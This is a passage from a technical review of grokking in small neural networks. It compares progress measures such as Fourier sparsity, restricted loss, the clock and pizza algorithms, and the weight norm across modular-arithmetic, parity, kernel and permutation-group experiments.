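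The larger difference from modular addition is in the test loss, which falls from the beginning in the linear model. A steadily rising margin would also make a network's test loss fall from the beginning. With 113 possible answers, the cross-entropy loss on a wrongly answered pair exceeds the size of its negative margin by at most 4.7. If s in the table above is one logit, a rise in the mean margin from −20 to −2 lowers the average test loss by at least 13 before accuracy has passed 2%. During the plateau, however, test loss stayed flat in the modular addition run of Nanda and colleagues and rose in the division run of Power and colleagues. The accuracy threshold makes the final rise steeper, but it cannot explain the plateau.

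### Memorized answers act as noise on unseen pairs

Nanda and colleagues attribute the high test loss during circuit formation to leftovers from memorization. To see how much these can hide, write the logit for answer c as the sum of a generalizing part and a memorizing part:

logit(c) = g(c) + r(c).

On unseen pairs, r(c) is unrelated to the correct answer, so it acts as noise. Suppose the generalizing part puts the correct answer's logit above all the others by G, and the memorizing part adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each of the 113 logits. The model is right if the correct logit is still higher than all 112 wrong ones, and the largest noise value among those is typically about 2.5σ. Test accuracy therefore depends only on G/σ.

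| G/σ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% (chance) |
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 4 | 91% |
| 5 | 99% |

When G equals σ, the generalizing part would get every pair right on its own, but the whole network gets only 8% right. The ratio G/σ can rise because G grows or because σ falls. If G stays at 3 while σ falls from 3 to 0.6, accuracy climbs from 8% to 99% even though the generalizing part hasn't grown.

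Weight decay can shrink the noise at about the speed needed to explain the cleanup phase. With the settings Nanda and colleagues used, a weight that receives no gradient from the loss shrinks fivefold in about 1,600 steps, and the cleanup phase in their main run lasted about 4,600 steps. The early rise in their key-frequency accuracy is direct evidence for masking.

Masking explains flat accuracy well but a flat test loss less well. While the noise dominates, the test loss is roughly the largest wrong logit minus the correct one, or 2.5σ − G. Each unit increase in G lowers the loss by one, however large the noise is. With σ = 10, the loss starts near 25, and a rise in G from 0 to 5 lowers it to about 20, which would be visible on a plot. For the loss to stay flat, either σ has to grow by 0.4 for every unit increase in G, or G has to stay small for most of the plateau. In the second case,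 G has to grow slowly at first and then faster.

### Growth that speeds itself up

The simplest curve of this kind is the logistic curve. Let x be the strength of the generalizing part as a fraction of its final value, and let it grow according to

dx/dt = x(1 − x)/τ.

The growth rate is proportional to x while x is small, and falls to zero as x approaches 1. The constant τ sets the unit of time. Starting from one millionth, x reaches 1% after 9.2 time constants, 10% after 11.6, 50% after 13.8 and 90% after 16.0. The rise from 10% to 90% takes only 4.4 time constants.

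The same equation applies throughout, so no new process starts when the wait ends. A smaller starting value lengthens the wait but not the rise. If x starts at one trillionth, it takes 27.6 time constants to reach one half, but the rise from 10% to 90% still takes 4.4. The rise therefore looks more sudden compared with the longer wait.

Whether this curve looks smooth depends on the vertical axis. On a linear axis, it is flat for about nine time constants and then rises sharply. On a logarithmic axis, it climbs in a straight line until it levels off near the end. Both plots are correct. A linear scale in logits shows how close the network is to answering correctly, because accuracy depends on differences between logits. A logarithmic scale is better for forecasting, because a straight line is easy to extend.

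The scale of excluded loss affects when it seems to start changing, because cross-entropy is almost flat at large positive margins. If deleting the key frequencies reduces the margin on a training pair from 20 to 10, the loss on that pair remains below 0.01, but a reduction from 0 to −10 raises the loss by at least 5. The curve can therefore look flat while the network is already relying more on those frequencies. Describing one measure as smooth and another as abrupt means little unless both are on comparable scales.

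### Sparse parity: hidden progress without memorization

The logistic curve is only an illustration, and real networks need not follow it. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) derives the growth law for one simple network on a specific task. The input is a list of n random signs, each +1 or −1. The label is the product of k of them, and the network must find which k. For n = 50 and k = 3 there are 19,600 possible sets. The product over any wrong set has zero correlation with the label, even if the set contains two of the three correct positions.

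Many kinds of network learned this task, including some with a single neuron. Most showed a long plateau in error followed by a rapid drop, but in two wider networks with polynomial neurons the error fell steadily from the start. In the main experiments the network received fresh examples at every step, so it had no fixed training set to memorize. A plateau can therefore occur without memorized answers to hide the progress. The same task also produced grokking when training used a small fixed training set and weight decay.

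Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject the idea that a plateau followed by a drop means the network searches at random until it gets lucky. A random search is more likely to find the answer on its first try than on any later one, but in a million runs none succeeded near the start. Runs that began from the same initial weights took similar times to learn even when they received different examples. Extra width stopped speeding up learning once networks were very wide, whereas in a random search every additional neuron would be another chance to find the answer.

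They conclude that progress measures must exist. They define these as scalar functions of the training algorithm's state, such as its weights, that predict the time until it succeeds. *Beyond Progress Measures* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines them more loosely, as any function of the parameters and the training step that shows whether the phenomenon has occurred. Test accuracy itself would meet this definition. The paper's own measure, the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers, changes almost identically with test loss, so it is no smoother than the test loss it is meant to explain.

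Barak and colleagues trace the hidden progress to what they call a Fourier gap. Here the Fourier components are products of input signs instead of waves. The coefficient f̂(S) of a function f is the average of f(x) times the product of the signs in the set S. If S has k members, f has a gap of γ at S when

|f̂(S⁻)| ≥ |f̂(S⁺)| + γ

for every set S⁻ made by removing one member of S and every set S⁺ made by adding one outsider.

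The gap matters because these coefficients are the gradients. For a single neuron whose weights all start at 1, the average gradient on the weight for position i is, up to sign, the coefficient of the correct set with i removed if i belongs to it, or with i added if it does not. Here f is essentially a majority vote of the inputs, which has a gap of order n^(−(k−1)/2). Relevant weights therefore receive slightly larger gradients than irrelevant ones from the first step, although this difference is not visible in the error.

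Barak and colleagues tracked progress by measuring the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value. This distance grew throughout the plateau and distinguished a network learning the parity from one trained on noise. It can also be computed without knowing the answer or having the finished network.

### Why the parity plateau ends so suddenly

The network for which Barak and colleagues derived the growth law divides the input into k blocks of m signs, with one relevant sign in each block. It computes a weighted sum for each block and multiplies the k sums together. If all weights start at 1 and training follows the exact average gradient in very small steps, the irrelevant weights never change. Each relevant weight v grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights, so

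dv/dt = v^(k−1).

For k = 3 the solution is v = 1/(1 − t), which grows faster than an exponential. The weight reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and it diverges at t = 1.

Noise from the irrelevant signs makes the plateau last longer. In each block they add a random number of typical size √m to the weighted sum, so the output is almost unrelated to the label until v is comparable with √m. For blocks of 100 signs, this happens when v is around 10, after roughly 90% of the training time, and for blocks of 10,000 it happens after roughly 99%. For k of at least 3, the exact theorem bounds the share of training time during which the error is below 49% but not yet zero as at most of order m^(1−k/2). Masking and self-reinforcing growth both contribute here, and the noise comes from the initial weights, not from memorized answers.

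The same weight also shows that whether a change looks smooth can depend on which quantity is plotted. The weight v seems to shoot up at the end of training, but its reciprocal, 1/v = 1 − t, falls in a straight line throughout.

### A kernel method that groks

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, obtained grokking on modular arithmetic without a neural network. They used a kernel machine, which predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to each training example. An ordinary kernel machine measures similarity with a fixed formula. Theirs, called a Recursive Feature Machine, improves the formula by repeating three steps:

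1. Solve exactly for the predictor that fits all the training pairs under the current similarity formula.
2. Calculate how sensitive the predictor's outputs are to each input direction. The result is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP: G = (1/n) Σᵢ JᵢJᵢᵀ, where n is the number of training examples and Jᵢ contains the derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs at example i.
3. Use the square root of G as the new feature matrix, so that directions with more influence count for more in the similarity formula.

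Step 2 takes derivatives of the outputs, but the method never uses gradient descent to reduce a loss. The training loss is numerically zero at every iteration.

With modulus 61, test accuracy and test loss hardly changed for about eight iterations, and then accuracy rose to 100% within a few more. Mallinar and colleagues checked whether averaging the loss over 61 outputs had hidden steady improvement in the correct one. The loss on the correct output alone followed the same curve, so averaging had not hidden any steady improvement. Even a small improvement would have been visible, because raising the correct output from 0 to 0.1 on every test pair would have reduced its squared error from 1 to 0.81.

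The feature matrix, on the other hand, was changing all along. In the finished machine, the block that links the first number to the second is circulant: each row repeats the row above, shifted by one place, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. The entries are therefore constant along wrapped diagonals, which is the symmetry one would expect from arithmetic on a cycle. Circulant deviation measures how far the block A is from this pattern:

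D(A) = (1/‖A‖²) Σⱼ Σᵢ (dⱼᵢ − d̄ⱼ)²,

where dⱼᵢ are the entries on wrapped diagonal j, d̄ⱼ is their average, and ‖A‖² is the sum of all squared entries in the block. It is zero for a circulant block and close to 1 for random entries that average zero. The second measure, AGOP alignment, is the cosine similarity between the current feature matrix and the final one, treating each as a long list of numbers. It equals 1 when the two are proportional.

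Both measures improved gradually, and almost linearly at first, while test loss was flat. An intervention supports the link between circulant structure and generalization. When Mallinar and colleagues transformed the inputs with a *random* circulant matrix, a standard kernel machine with no feature learning also generalized. With the same transformation and 17.5% of the table as training data, neural networks reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs, while networks trained on the original inputs did not reach it in 3,000.

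AGOP alignment is weaker evidence than circulant deviation because it compares each run with its own endpoint. It always ends at 1, so only the timing of its rise is informative. Both measures also require knowing something in advance: the trained model for AGOP alignment, and the structure it will learn for circulant deviation. The pattern was less consistent in neural networks. The measures improved for 5 to 10 epochs before test loss did, but circulant deviation was slow to start improving for addition and subtraction.

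This result limits how generally the masking account can apply. The machine has no network weights to decay, and it solves for a new predictor at each iteration, so it has no old answers to remove gradually. Mallinar and colleagues therefore argue that weight size and circuit efficiency cannot explain grokking in general. These mechanisms may still operate in transformers, where the evidence for them was found.

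Mallinar and colleagues also argue against the view that such jumps are generally artifacts of the metric, because continuous test metrics stayed flat as well. They disagree with Schaeffer and colleagues less than it seems, since they studied training time and Schaeffer and colleagues studied model size. When Mallinar and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead, test accuracy rose fairly sharply at around 25% of the table but test loss improved gradually, and they accept that this jump may be an artifact.

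### What smoothness does and does not prove

A measure that improves steadily through the plateau is good evidence against blind search and against a mechanism that appears all at once when accuracy rises. The parity and kernel experiments support the claim that progress is gradual, but they do not show what happens in the limit of infinite size.

The two solvable models above both have smooth internal variables but behave differently in that limit. The equations of Levi and colleagues already assume infinitely many input dimensions and training examples, and accuracy still changes smoothly over time. In the parity network of Barak and colleagues, the relevant weight changes smoothly at every block size, but the drop in error takes up a smaller fraction of training as the blocks grow, and approaches a step. A smooth curve for the internal variable at one size is therefore not enough to identify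 which kind of model produced it.

Both of these limits concern training time, but smoothness can also mislead when the horizontal axis is a control parameter such as the training fraction, especially after averaging. Suppose every network ends up either at chance or at 100%, and the share that reaches 100% rises gradually with the amount of data. Average accuracy would then rise smoothly even though no single network ends up in between. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists two-peaked distributions over random seeds among the discontinuities that persist when researchers switch to continuous metrics.

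In response to the criticism by Schaeffer and colleagues, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) looks for transitions in continuous internal measures instead of accuracy. This removes the artifact caused by accuracy's threshold, but researchers still need to compare several system sizes and plot the final value of each run separately before averaging.

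## Do Fourier measures still work when networks can learn different algorithms?

The key frequencies of one network can't be used to measure another, because each training run ends up with its own set. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers on addition modulo 59, changing only the random seed. Most had three to five key frequencies, spread roughly evenly over all the possible values. A single frequency tracked across these runs would grow in a few networks and disappear in the rest, although all of them had learned to add.

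This happens because the task has a symmetry. Suppose we relabel every number x as mx modulo P, for some fixed m. The addition table stays the same, since m(a + b) = ma + mb, but a wave with k cycles turns into a wave with km cycles. When P is prime, we can turn any frequency into any other by choosing the right m, so no frequency is better than the rest. The random initial weights and the random choice of training pairs determine which frequencies a network learns.

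Similarly, iron can magnetize in any direction, so the average magnetization over many samples is zero even if each sample is fully magnetized. Physicists therefore use the magnitude of the magnetization and ignore its direction. A Fourier measure that works across runs must also keep its value when two frequencies swap places.

For composite moduli, the frequencies are no longer interchangeable. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) found that networks trained modulo 66 favoured frequencies that share a factor with 66.

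### Two measures that treat all frequencies alike

The Gini coefficient meets this requirement because it sorts the strengths of the waves before comparing them. The inverse participation ratio (IPR) meets it by adding up the same function of every strength. For waves of strength x₁ to xₙ,

IPR = Σᵢ xᵢ⁴ / (Σᵢ xᵢ²)².

If m waves are equally strong and the rest are absent, the IPR is 1/m, so its reciprocal is roughly the number of waves in use. Four frequencies are enough to compare the two measures:

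| Strengths | Gini coefficient | IPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 1, 3, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 1 |

Moving the strong wave from the first frequency to the second changes neither the IPR nor the Gini coefficient. But the two measures rank "3, 1, 1, 1" and "1, 1, 0, 0" in opposite orders of concentration. The fourth powers in the IPR give most of the weight to the strongest wave, while the Gini coefficient is more sensitive to the weak waves that remain. The IPR should therefore rise as soon as a few waves stand out, and the Gini coefficient should keep rising while the others disappear.

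It also matters whether the measure applies to a whole matrix or to one neuron at a time. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, calculate the IPR for each of 128 neurons and take the average. Their sum counts k and P − k as separate frequencies although they describe the same wave, so a neuron tuned to a single wave scores 1/2. Random weights score about 0.02 to 0.03.

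Averaging over neurons makes a large difference in their simplest network, with one hidden layer and no embedding. It generalizes perfectly modulo 97, and its neurons become periodic, but different neurons use different frequencies, so about 45 of the 48 possible frequencies are needed to account for 99% of the power in the first layer. A Gini coefficient for the whole matrix would be low, as if the network had no Fourier structure. In their transformer, about four frequencies account for 90% of the power in the embedding, so either measure would work. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer is enough to reduce the frequencies used from all of them to a few.

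When a measure changes may also depend on which layer it is applied to. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), the last layer in modular-addition networks typically becomes visibly organized before the embedding has settled.

### Clocks and pizzas

Networks can use the same waves in different ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, like the network Nanda and colleagues studied. The other had constant attention, so it always weighted the two inputs equally. Both reached 100% accuracy, and both placed the numbers 0 to 58 around circles in their embeddings, the shape a cosine and a sine of the same frequency make when plotted against each other.

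Zhong and colleagues concluded that the network with ordinary attention used Fourier multiplication, which they call the clock algorithm. Each number is an angle, and the network adds the two angles as one adds hours on a clock face. For one frequency, with w = 2πk/P, the logits are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c)).

Adding angles this way requires multiplying the coordinates of the two points, which is difficult with constant attention. The second network used what they call the pizza algorithm, which works inside the circle:

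1. The embedding places a and b on the circle at angles wa and wb.
2. Attention averages the two points. Their midpoint is cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)). It lies on a line through the centre whose angle is half of w(a + b).
3. The neurons double this angle. They can do so with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) add up to an absolute value.
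4. The output weights compare the doubled angle with wc for every answer c.

The length of the midpoint carries through to the end, so the logits have an extra factor:

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

Yip and colleagues worked out the third step in more detail. Each neuron responds most strongly to one direction, and these directions are spread over the whole circle. The neurons' combined output approximates an integral, with each neuron supplying one rectangle under the curve, and the exact integral gives the doubled angle. In the paper's main network, the approximation was off by 3–5%.

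The pizza algorithm struggles with pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is near the centre, where its direction is hard to read. With P = 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the extra factor drops to 0.027 for the worst pairs. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the constant-attention network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. The full network has several circles, and a pair that is opposite on one is usually not opposite on the others.

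The single-circle logits are also good evidence that this network uses the pizza algorithm. The pizza formula explained over 99% of their variance on each of three circles, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

### How to tell them apart

Zhong and colleagues propose two metrics. Gradient symmetricity asks whether the network treats its two inputs interchangeably. For a pair (a, b) and an answer c, it compares the gradient of the logit Q with respect to the embedding of a with the gradient with respect to the embedding of b:

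s = average over (a, b, c) of cos∠(∂Q/∂E_a, ∂Q/∂E_b).

A pizza's output depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so both gradients are the same and s is 1. For an exact clock with one frequency, the gradients point at angles w(c − b) and w(c − a), so the cosine between them is cos(w(a − b)), which averages to zero. The network with constant attention had an s of 99.37%, and the one with ordinary attention had an s of 33.36%. The second network is clearly not a pizza, but its s is also well above the zero expected for an exact clock.

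Distance irrelevance measures how little the logit of the correct answer depends on the difference a − b. In a pizza network with one frequency, this logit depends only on that difference. The metric is the standard deviation of the correct logit among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. The pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. Zhong and colleagues describe 0 to 0.4 as typical of pizzas and 0.4 to 1 as typical of clocks.

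The metric is harder to interpret for clocks. In an exact clock, every correct logit is the same, so both standard deviations are zero and the ratio is undefined. A high score therefore comes from the network's imperfections, and other algorithms can also produce high scores.

Both metrics could track a run throughout training, since they can be computed at any checkpoint. In a network with ordinary attention, Zhong and colleagues saw a pizza-like pattern early in training that gradually disappeared. The algorithm can therefore change during a run while the embedding remains a set of circles.

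### How sharply the algorithm changes with the architecture

Zhong and colleagues moved between the two designs by mixing constant and ordinary attention, using an attention rate that runs from 0 (fully constant) to 1 (fully ordinary). At a width of 128 (the number of values the network uses to represent each input), networks with low rates were mostly pizzas and those with high rates were mostly clocks. As they increased the width from 32 to 512, the boundary rose almost linearly, so wider networks needed a higher rate to become clocks. After several tries at width 1,024, they found a pizza with fully ordinary attention.

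"The Clock and the Pizza" calls this a sharp phase transition. Unlike most grokking plots, the experiment's plot has a control parameter on the horizontal axis, with trained networks at every point. But the experiment keeps P at 59 and does not test whether the change becomes steeper in larger systems. The paper also describes the change as continuous and suggests that some networks near the boundary are hybrids, with clocks on some circles and pizzas on others. These results fit a crossover as well as a true transition.

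The experiment provides little evidence about grokking itself. Zhong and colleagues trained on 80% of the table to save time, and with that much data the delay before generalization is usually short or absent, so their results mainly describe the networks at the end of training.

Both algorithms start from circular embeddings, so Fourier sparsity in the embedding cannot distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues measured how closely each of the four main directions of variation in the embedding follows a single wave. Both of their example networks scored about 99.8%. A high Gini coefficient or IPR thus shows that a periodic solution has formed, but not how the network uses it.

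However, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% validation accuracy scored above 99.5%, as did 6–12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others had embeddings shaped like lines or looping three-dimensional curves. These embeddings may still contain waves. If two frequencies are about equally strong, the main directions of variation can each mix both, which lowers this score but leaves the Gini coefficient high. It remains open how many of these networks would also appear dense on a Fourier measure.

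### What restricted loss measures in a pizza network

Restricted loss keeps only products of a key-frequency wave in a and a key-frequency wave in b. A clock consists entirely of such products, so it loses nothing. To see what happens to a pizza, write x = w(a − b) and expand the extra factor as a sum of waves:

|cos(x/2)| = 2/π + (4/3π) cos x − (4/15π) cos 2x + …

Each term multiplies cos(w(a + b − c)). The first gives (2/π) cos(w(a + b − c)), which is a clock logit and survives. The second gives

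(2/3π) · [cos(w(2a − c)) + cos(w(2b − c))].

These waves have twice the key frequency and depend on only one input, so restricted loss deletes them. The third term combines a wave of three times the key frequency in one input with a wave of the key frequency in the other. Restricted loss deletes this term and all later ones too. Overlaps between different key frequencies do not restore any of the deleted terms.

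The remaining part is the clock formula multiplied by the average of the extra factor. On a finite table with odd P, this average is 1/(P sin(π/2P)), which for P = 59 is 0.6367, almost exactly 2/π. This part accounts for 8/π², or 81%, of the variance of the pizza's logits. The second term accounts for another 18%, and all the others together for less than 1%.

Restricted loss is therefore the loss of an idealized network that has the same margin on every pair. In the real pizza, the factor on a single circle ranges from 0.027 to 1. Cross-entropy is a convex function of this factor, so replacing the factor by its average can lower the average loss but never raise it. Even a pizza with no memorization left would thus have a restricted loss below its true loss. A gap between the two losses suggests leftover memorization in a clock, but in a pizza part of the gap comes from the measure itself.

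Excluded loss has the opposite problem, because deleting the key-frequency patterns leaves part of the algorithm in place. The remaining logits have a factor of |cos(w(a − b)/2)| − 2/π. For each frequency, this factor is positive on about 56% of input pairs, where that frequency's contribution still favours the correct answer. Excluded loss should still rise as a network learns the pizza algorithm, but it understates how much the network depends on its key frequencies.

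Real pizzas may be closer to the idealized network than the formula suggests. When Yip and colleagues fitted the complete logits of their main pizza network, the clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the pizza formula only 86%. They traced this to weaker waves at twice each key frequency, which contribute a term proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the second term of the expansion with its sign reversed. If it cancelled that term completely, the factor would stay between 0.42 and 0.72 for every pair, and no pair would be hard to classify. Zhong and colleagues had already found this correction, which they call an accompanying pizza. In one constant-attention network after 600 epochs, removing an accompanying circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. They suspect that weight decay later makes these circles less important. If so, the size of the error in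 restricted loss would depend on the stage of training and the strength of weight decay.

Mehendale and Chopra use a variant that avoids the problem. For each input pair, they keep only the key-frequency waves in the list of logits over the possible answers c. The pizza factor is the same for every c, so this filter preserves it, and the hard pairs remain hard. However, the filter is coarser. With five key frequencies and P = 97, it keeps 10 of the 96 directions in which the logits can differ, including any memorized noise in those directions, while the original method keeps only 21 of 9,409 patterns. It makes sense to compute both versions for a network that might have learned the pizza algorithm.

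### Extending the measures to other groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. The 120 permutations of five objects form another group, in which the order of combination matters. These permutations have no obvious arrangement on a circle.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, replace waves with representations. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a, such that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. Every finite group has a fixed list of irreducible representations, which cannot be split into smaller ones. For addition modulo P, these are essentially rotations by 2πka/P, one for each frequency k. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

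1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get the matrix of the combined element ab.
3. For each answer c, calculate the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c.

The trace is largest when c = ab. For rotations it equals 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock algorithm is a special case. In the general case, key representations take the place of key frequencies.

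The matching progress measure is what Chughtai and colleagues call logit similarity, the correlation between the network's logits and the trace for each representation. A network trained on the permutations of five objects scored 0.767 for the standard representation, 0.509 for the sign representation, and zero for the rest. Together, these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Keeping only the part of the logits they explained lowered the test loss by 70%, much as keeping only the key frequencies lowers it in modular addition.

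The sign representation appeared at around epoch 250 and the standard representation at around epoch 50,000. The sign only shows whether a permutation is even or odd, which narrows 120 possible answers to 60. A single measure of overall sparsity would make these two events hard to tell apart.

Sparsity is also harder to define here. All frequencies are equivalent when P is prime, but the irreducible representations of this group differ in size. The sign representation has one entry, while the standard representation is a 4 × 4 matrix with 16. A random embedding would contain about 16 times as much of the standard representation as of the sign, so using a Gini coefficient or IPR would first require correcting for size.

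Chughtai and colleagues found that which representations networks learned, how many, and in what order all varied between runs. They conclude that networks share a family of solutions but that the details of each network are arbitrary. Even the shared family is disputed. McCracken and colleagues cite Stander and colleagues (2024), who reverse-engineered networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and found a different mechanism, based on subsets of the group called cosets. If that finding is right, high logit similarity shows that a network's outputs match the representations, but not that the network multiplies matrices to produce those outputs.

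### Are clocks and pizzas one phase?

McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks, pizzas and simpler networks without attention all follow one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem says, for example, that a number's remainders modulo 7 and 13 determine the number modulo 91. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each remainder leaves a set of candidates, called a coset, and only one number belongs to both sets.

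A prime modulus has no such factors, but a wave can do something similar. A neuron tuned to frequency k is active for answers near the peaks of its wave. Those answers form an approximate coset, and several frequencies together leave only one answer that fits them all. McCracken and colleagues prove that few frequencies are needed. Suppose m frequencies are drawn at random and the logits are the sum of their clock terms. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer beats every other by more than δm if

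m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.95, six frequencies are enough. The number grows only with the logarithm of n, and so did the number of frequencies in their trained clocks, pizzas and multilayer networks.

They also found that, in all the architectures they tested, the input to most first-layer neurons is close to a wave in a plus a wave in b. This conflicts with Nanda and colleagues' account, in which neurons already contain products of the two waves.

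Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and claim that the clock does not occur in practice. They grouped neurons by frequency and plotted the inputs to each group for every pair (a, b). In a pizza the points fill a disc, as the midpoints between pairs of points on a circle should. A network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock produced the same disc, with two dimensions explaining over 99% of the variance. Only networks that receive the two embeddings side by side, without adding or averaging them, produced a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which takes four dimensions.

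The disc is good evidence that the two kinds of network have more in common than their names suggest, but it does not explain the difference in gradient symmetricity. A network whose output depended only on the sum of the two embeddings would score 100%, and the supposed clock scored 33%. The mismatch may arise because gradients reflect how the network would respond to slightly altered embeddings, which never occur in the data, while the disc describes only the 59 × 59 real inputs. The difference in distance irrelevance is easier to reconcile with the disc, since a pizza that corrects its weak pairs can have logits like a clock's.

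Whether clocks and pizzas count as one phase depends on the question. Two networks with different key frequencies belong to the same phase, because relabelling the numbers turns one solution into the other, just as rotating a magnet turns one direction of magnetization into another. No relabelling turns a clock into a pizza, so they are more like two crystal forms of ice, which differ in structure but are both solid.

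It seems reasonable to treat clocks and pizzas as one phase when asking whether a network has grokked. Both generalize and rely on a small number of waves, while a lookup table does neither. The argument that they share an abstract algorithm adds less support than it might seem to, because McCracken and colleagues define that algorithm broadly enough to count both as ways of carrying it out. The difference still matters when asking how a network computes its answers or when interpreting restricted loss.

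### Fourier concentration also rises in networks that never grok

A measure that works for both the clock and pizza algorithms must also stay low in networks that don't generalize. Mehendale and Chopra tested whether a rise in the Fourier IPR can warn of grokking. They trained networks on addition modulo 97 and counted generalization as starting at 95% test accuracy. For each run, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the IPR over an initial window of training and raised an alarm once the IPR was more than three standard deviations above that mean.

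The controls were five simple networks trained on randomly shuffled answers and seven transformers that memorized their training pairs but did not reach 95% test accuracy within 25,000 steps.

| Network | Initial window (steps) | Alarm before onset | Median lead time (steps) | Alarm in runs that never grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 2,500 | 15 of 15 | 10,000 | 5 of 5 |
| One hidden layer | 5,000 | 15 of 15 | 7,500 | 5 of 5 |
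| One hidden layer | 10,000 | 15 of 15 | 2,500 | 5 of 5 |
| Transformer | 2,500 | 14 of 14 | 7,625 | 7 of 7 |
| Transformer | 5,000 | 14 of 14 | 5,250 | 7 of 7 |
| Transformer | 10,000 | 9 of 9 | 1,000 | 7 of 7 |

The alarm looks excellent in the other columns, but the last column shows that it is worthless as an early warning, because it went off in every run whether or not the network ever generalized. The lead times are also misleading. In the simple networks, the alarm nearly always went off at the first measurement after the window closed, so the length of the window determined the lead time. A quantity that drifts slowly upwards will eventually cross such a threshold, particularly if it varied little during the window.

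The five networks trained on shuffled answers are stronger controls than the seven transformers. Shuffled answers follow no rule, so those networks could never have generalized, and their alarms were certainly false. The transformers trained on the real task and might only have been slow, so some of their alarms may have been correct but very early. Four of the seven ended with test accuracies between 8% and 13%, well above the 1% expected by chance, and one of the successful runs took 21,000 steps to generalize. This explanation is less convincing for the other three, which ended at 2–4%.

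The test measures whether the IPR rises above each run's own starting level. It does not rule out that the IPR ends up much higher in networks that grok, which could still make it useful for telling the two phases apart after training. Mehendale and Chopra adapted the measure from Doshi and colleagues (2024), who used it to separate generalizing from memorizing neurons. To serve as an order parameter, the IPR would need a fixed threshold that holds across seeds and architectures and that networks trained on shuffled answers never reach.

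## Is the weight norm an order parameter or a control on timing?

The weight norm treats all the weights of a network as one long list and measures its length:

‖W‖ = √(Σᵢ wᵢ²).

The weight norm takes almost no compute to measure and, unlike the Fourier measures, requires no knowledge of the task. It also tends to change around the time of grokking. In the main run of Nanda and colleagues, it fell sharply during cleanup. According to *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023), the fall usually starts before test accuracy climbs. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked 14 runs with a clear delay, and in all of them the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization.

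These observations could mean that a smaller norm allows the network to generalize, or that generalizing allows the network to work with a smaller norm.

### Which comes first?

*Omnigrok* (by Liu, Michaud and Tegmark) defends the first explanation. Its experiments held the norm fixed by rescaling the weights after every step, minimized the training loss at each norm, and plotted both losses against the norm. The training loss looks like an L: high at small norms, then close to zero at every norm above a certain value. The test loss looks like a U, with its minimum near a critical norm w_c. A network well above w_c can fit its training data without generalizing. Its training loss is then almost flat, so only weight decay still moves it. If the norm starts at w₀ and shrinks at rate γ, it reaches w_c after a time

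t = ln(w₀/w_c)/γ.

The delay should therefore be inversely proportional to the weight decay. This held across about two orders of magnitude in a transformer trained on addition modulo 113. Holding the weight norm at 0.8 times its initial value nearly eliminated grokking in the same transformer.

The formula is incomplete, though. With the settings of Nanda and colleagues, 8,000 epochs of unopposed decay, the length of circuit formation in their main run, would shrink the weights about 3,000-fold. *Omnigrok* adds a second stage for tasks like this. Once the norm is small enough for the gradient of the training loss to oppose further decay, the two nearly balance, and the network moves slowly towards a better representation that needs less norm.

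Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue for the opposite causal order, in which the norm falls because the generalizing circuit takes over. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small norm. The memorizing circuit forms quickly but is inefficient, while the generalizing circuit forms slowly and is efficient. Once both exist, training can keep the logits large with a smaller norm by strengthening the generalizing circuit and weakening the memorizing one.

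If this account is right, a lookup table should need more norm for every additional example, while a general rule should not. Varma and colleagues checked this by training some networks on random answers, which can only be memorized, and others on enough data that they relied almost entirely on the generalizing circuit. The norm needed for a given logit rose with the size of the training set in the first group and stayed flat in the second. There should therefore be a critical amount of data at which the two circuits are equally efficient, and changing the strength of weight decay should not change that amount.

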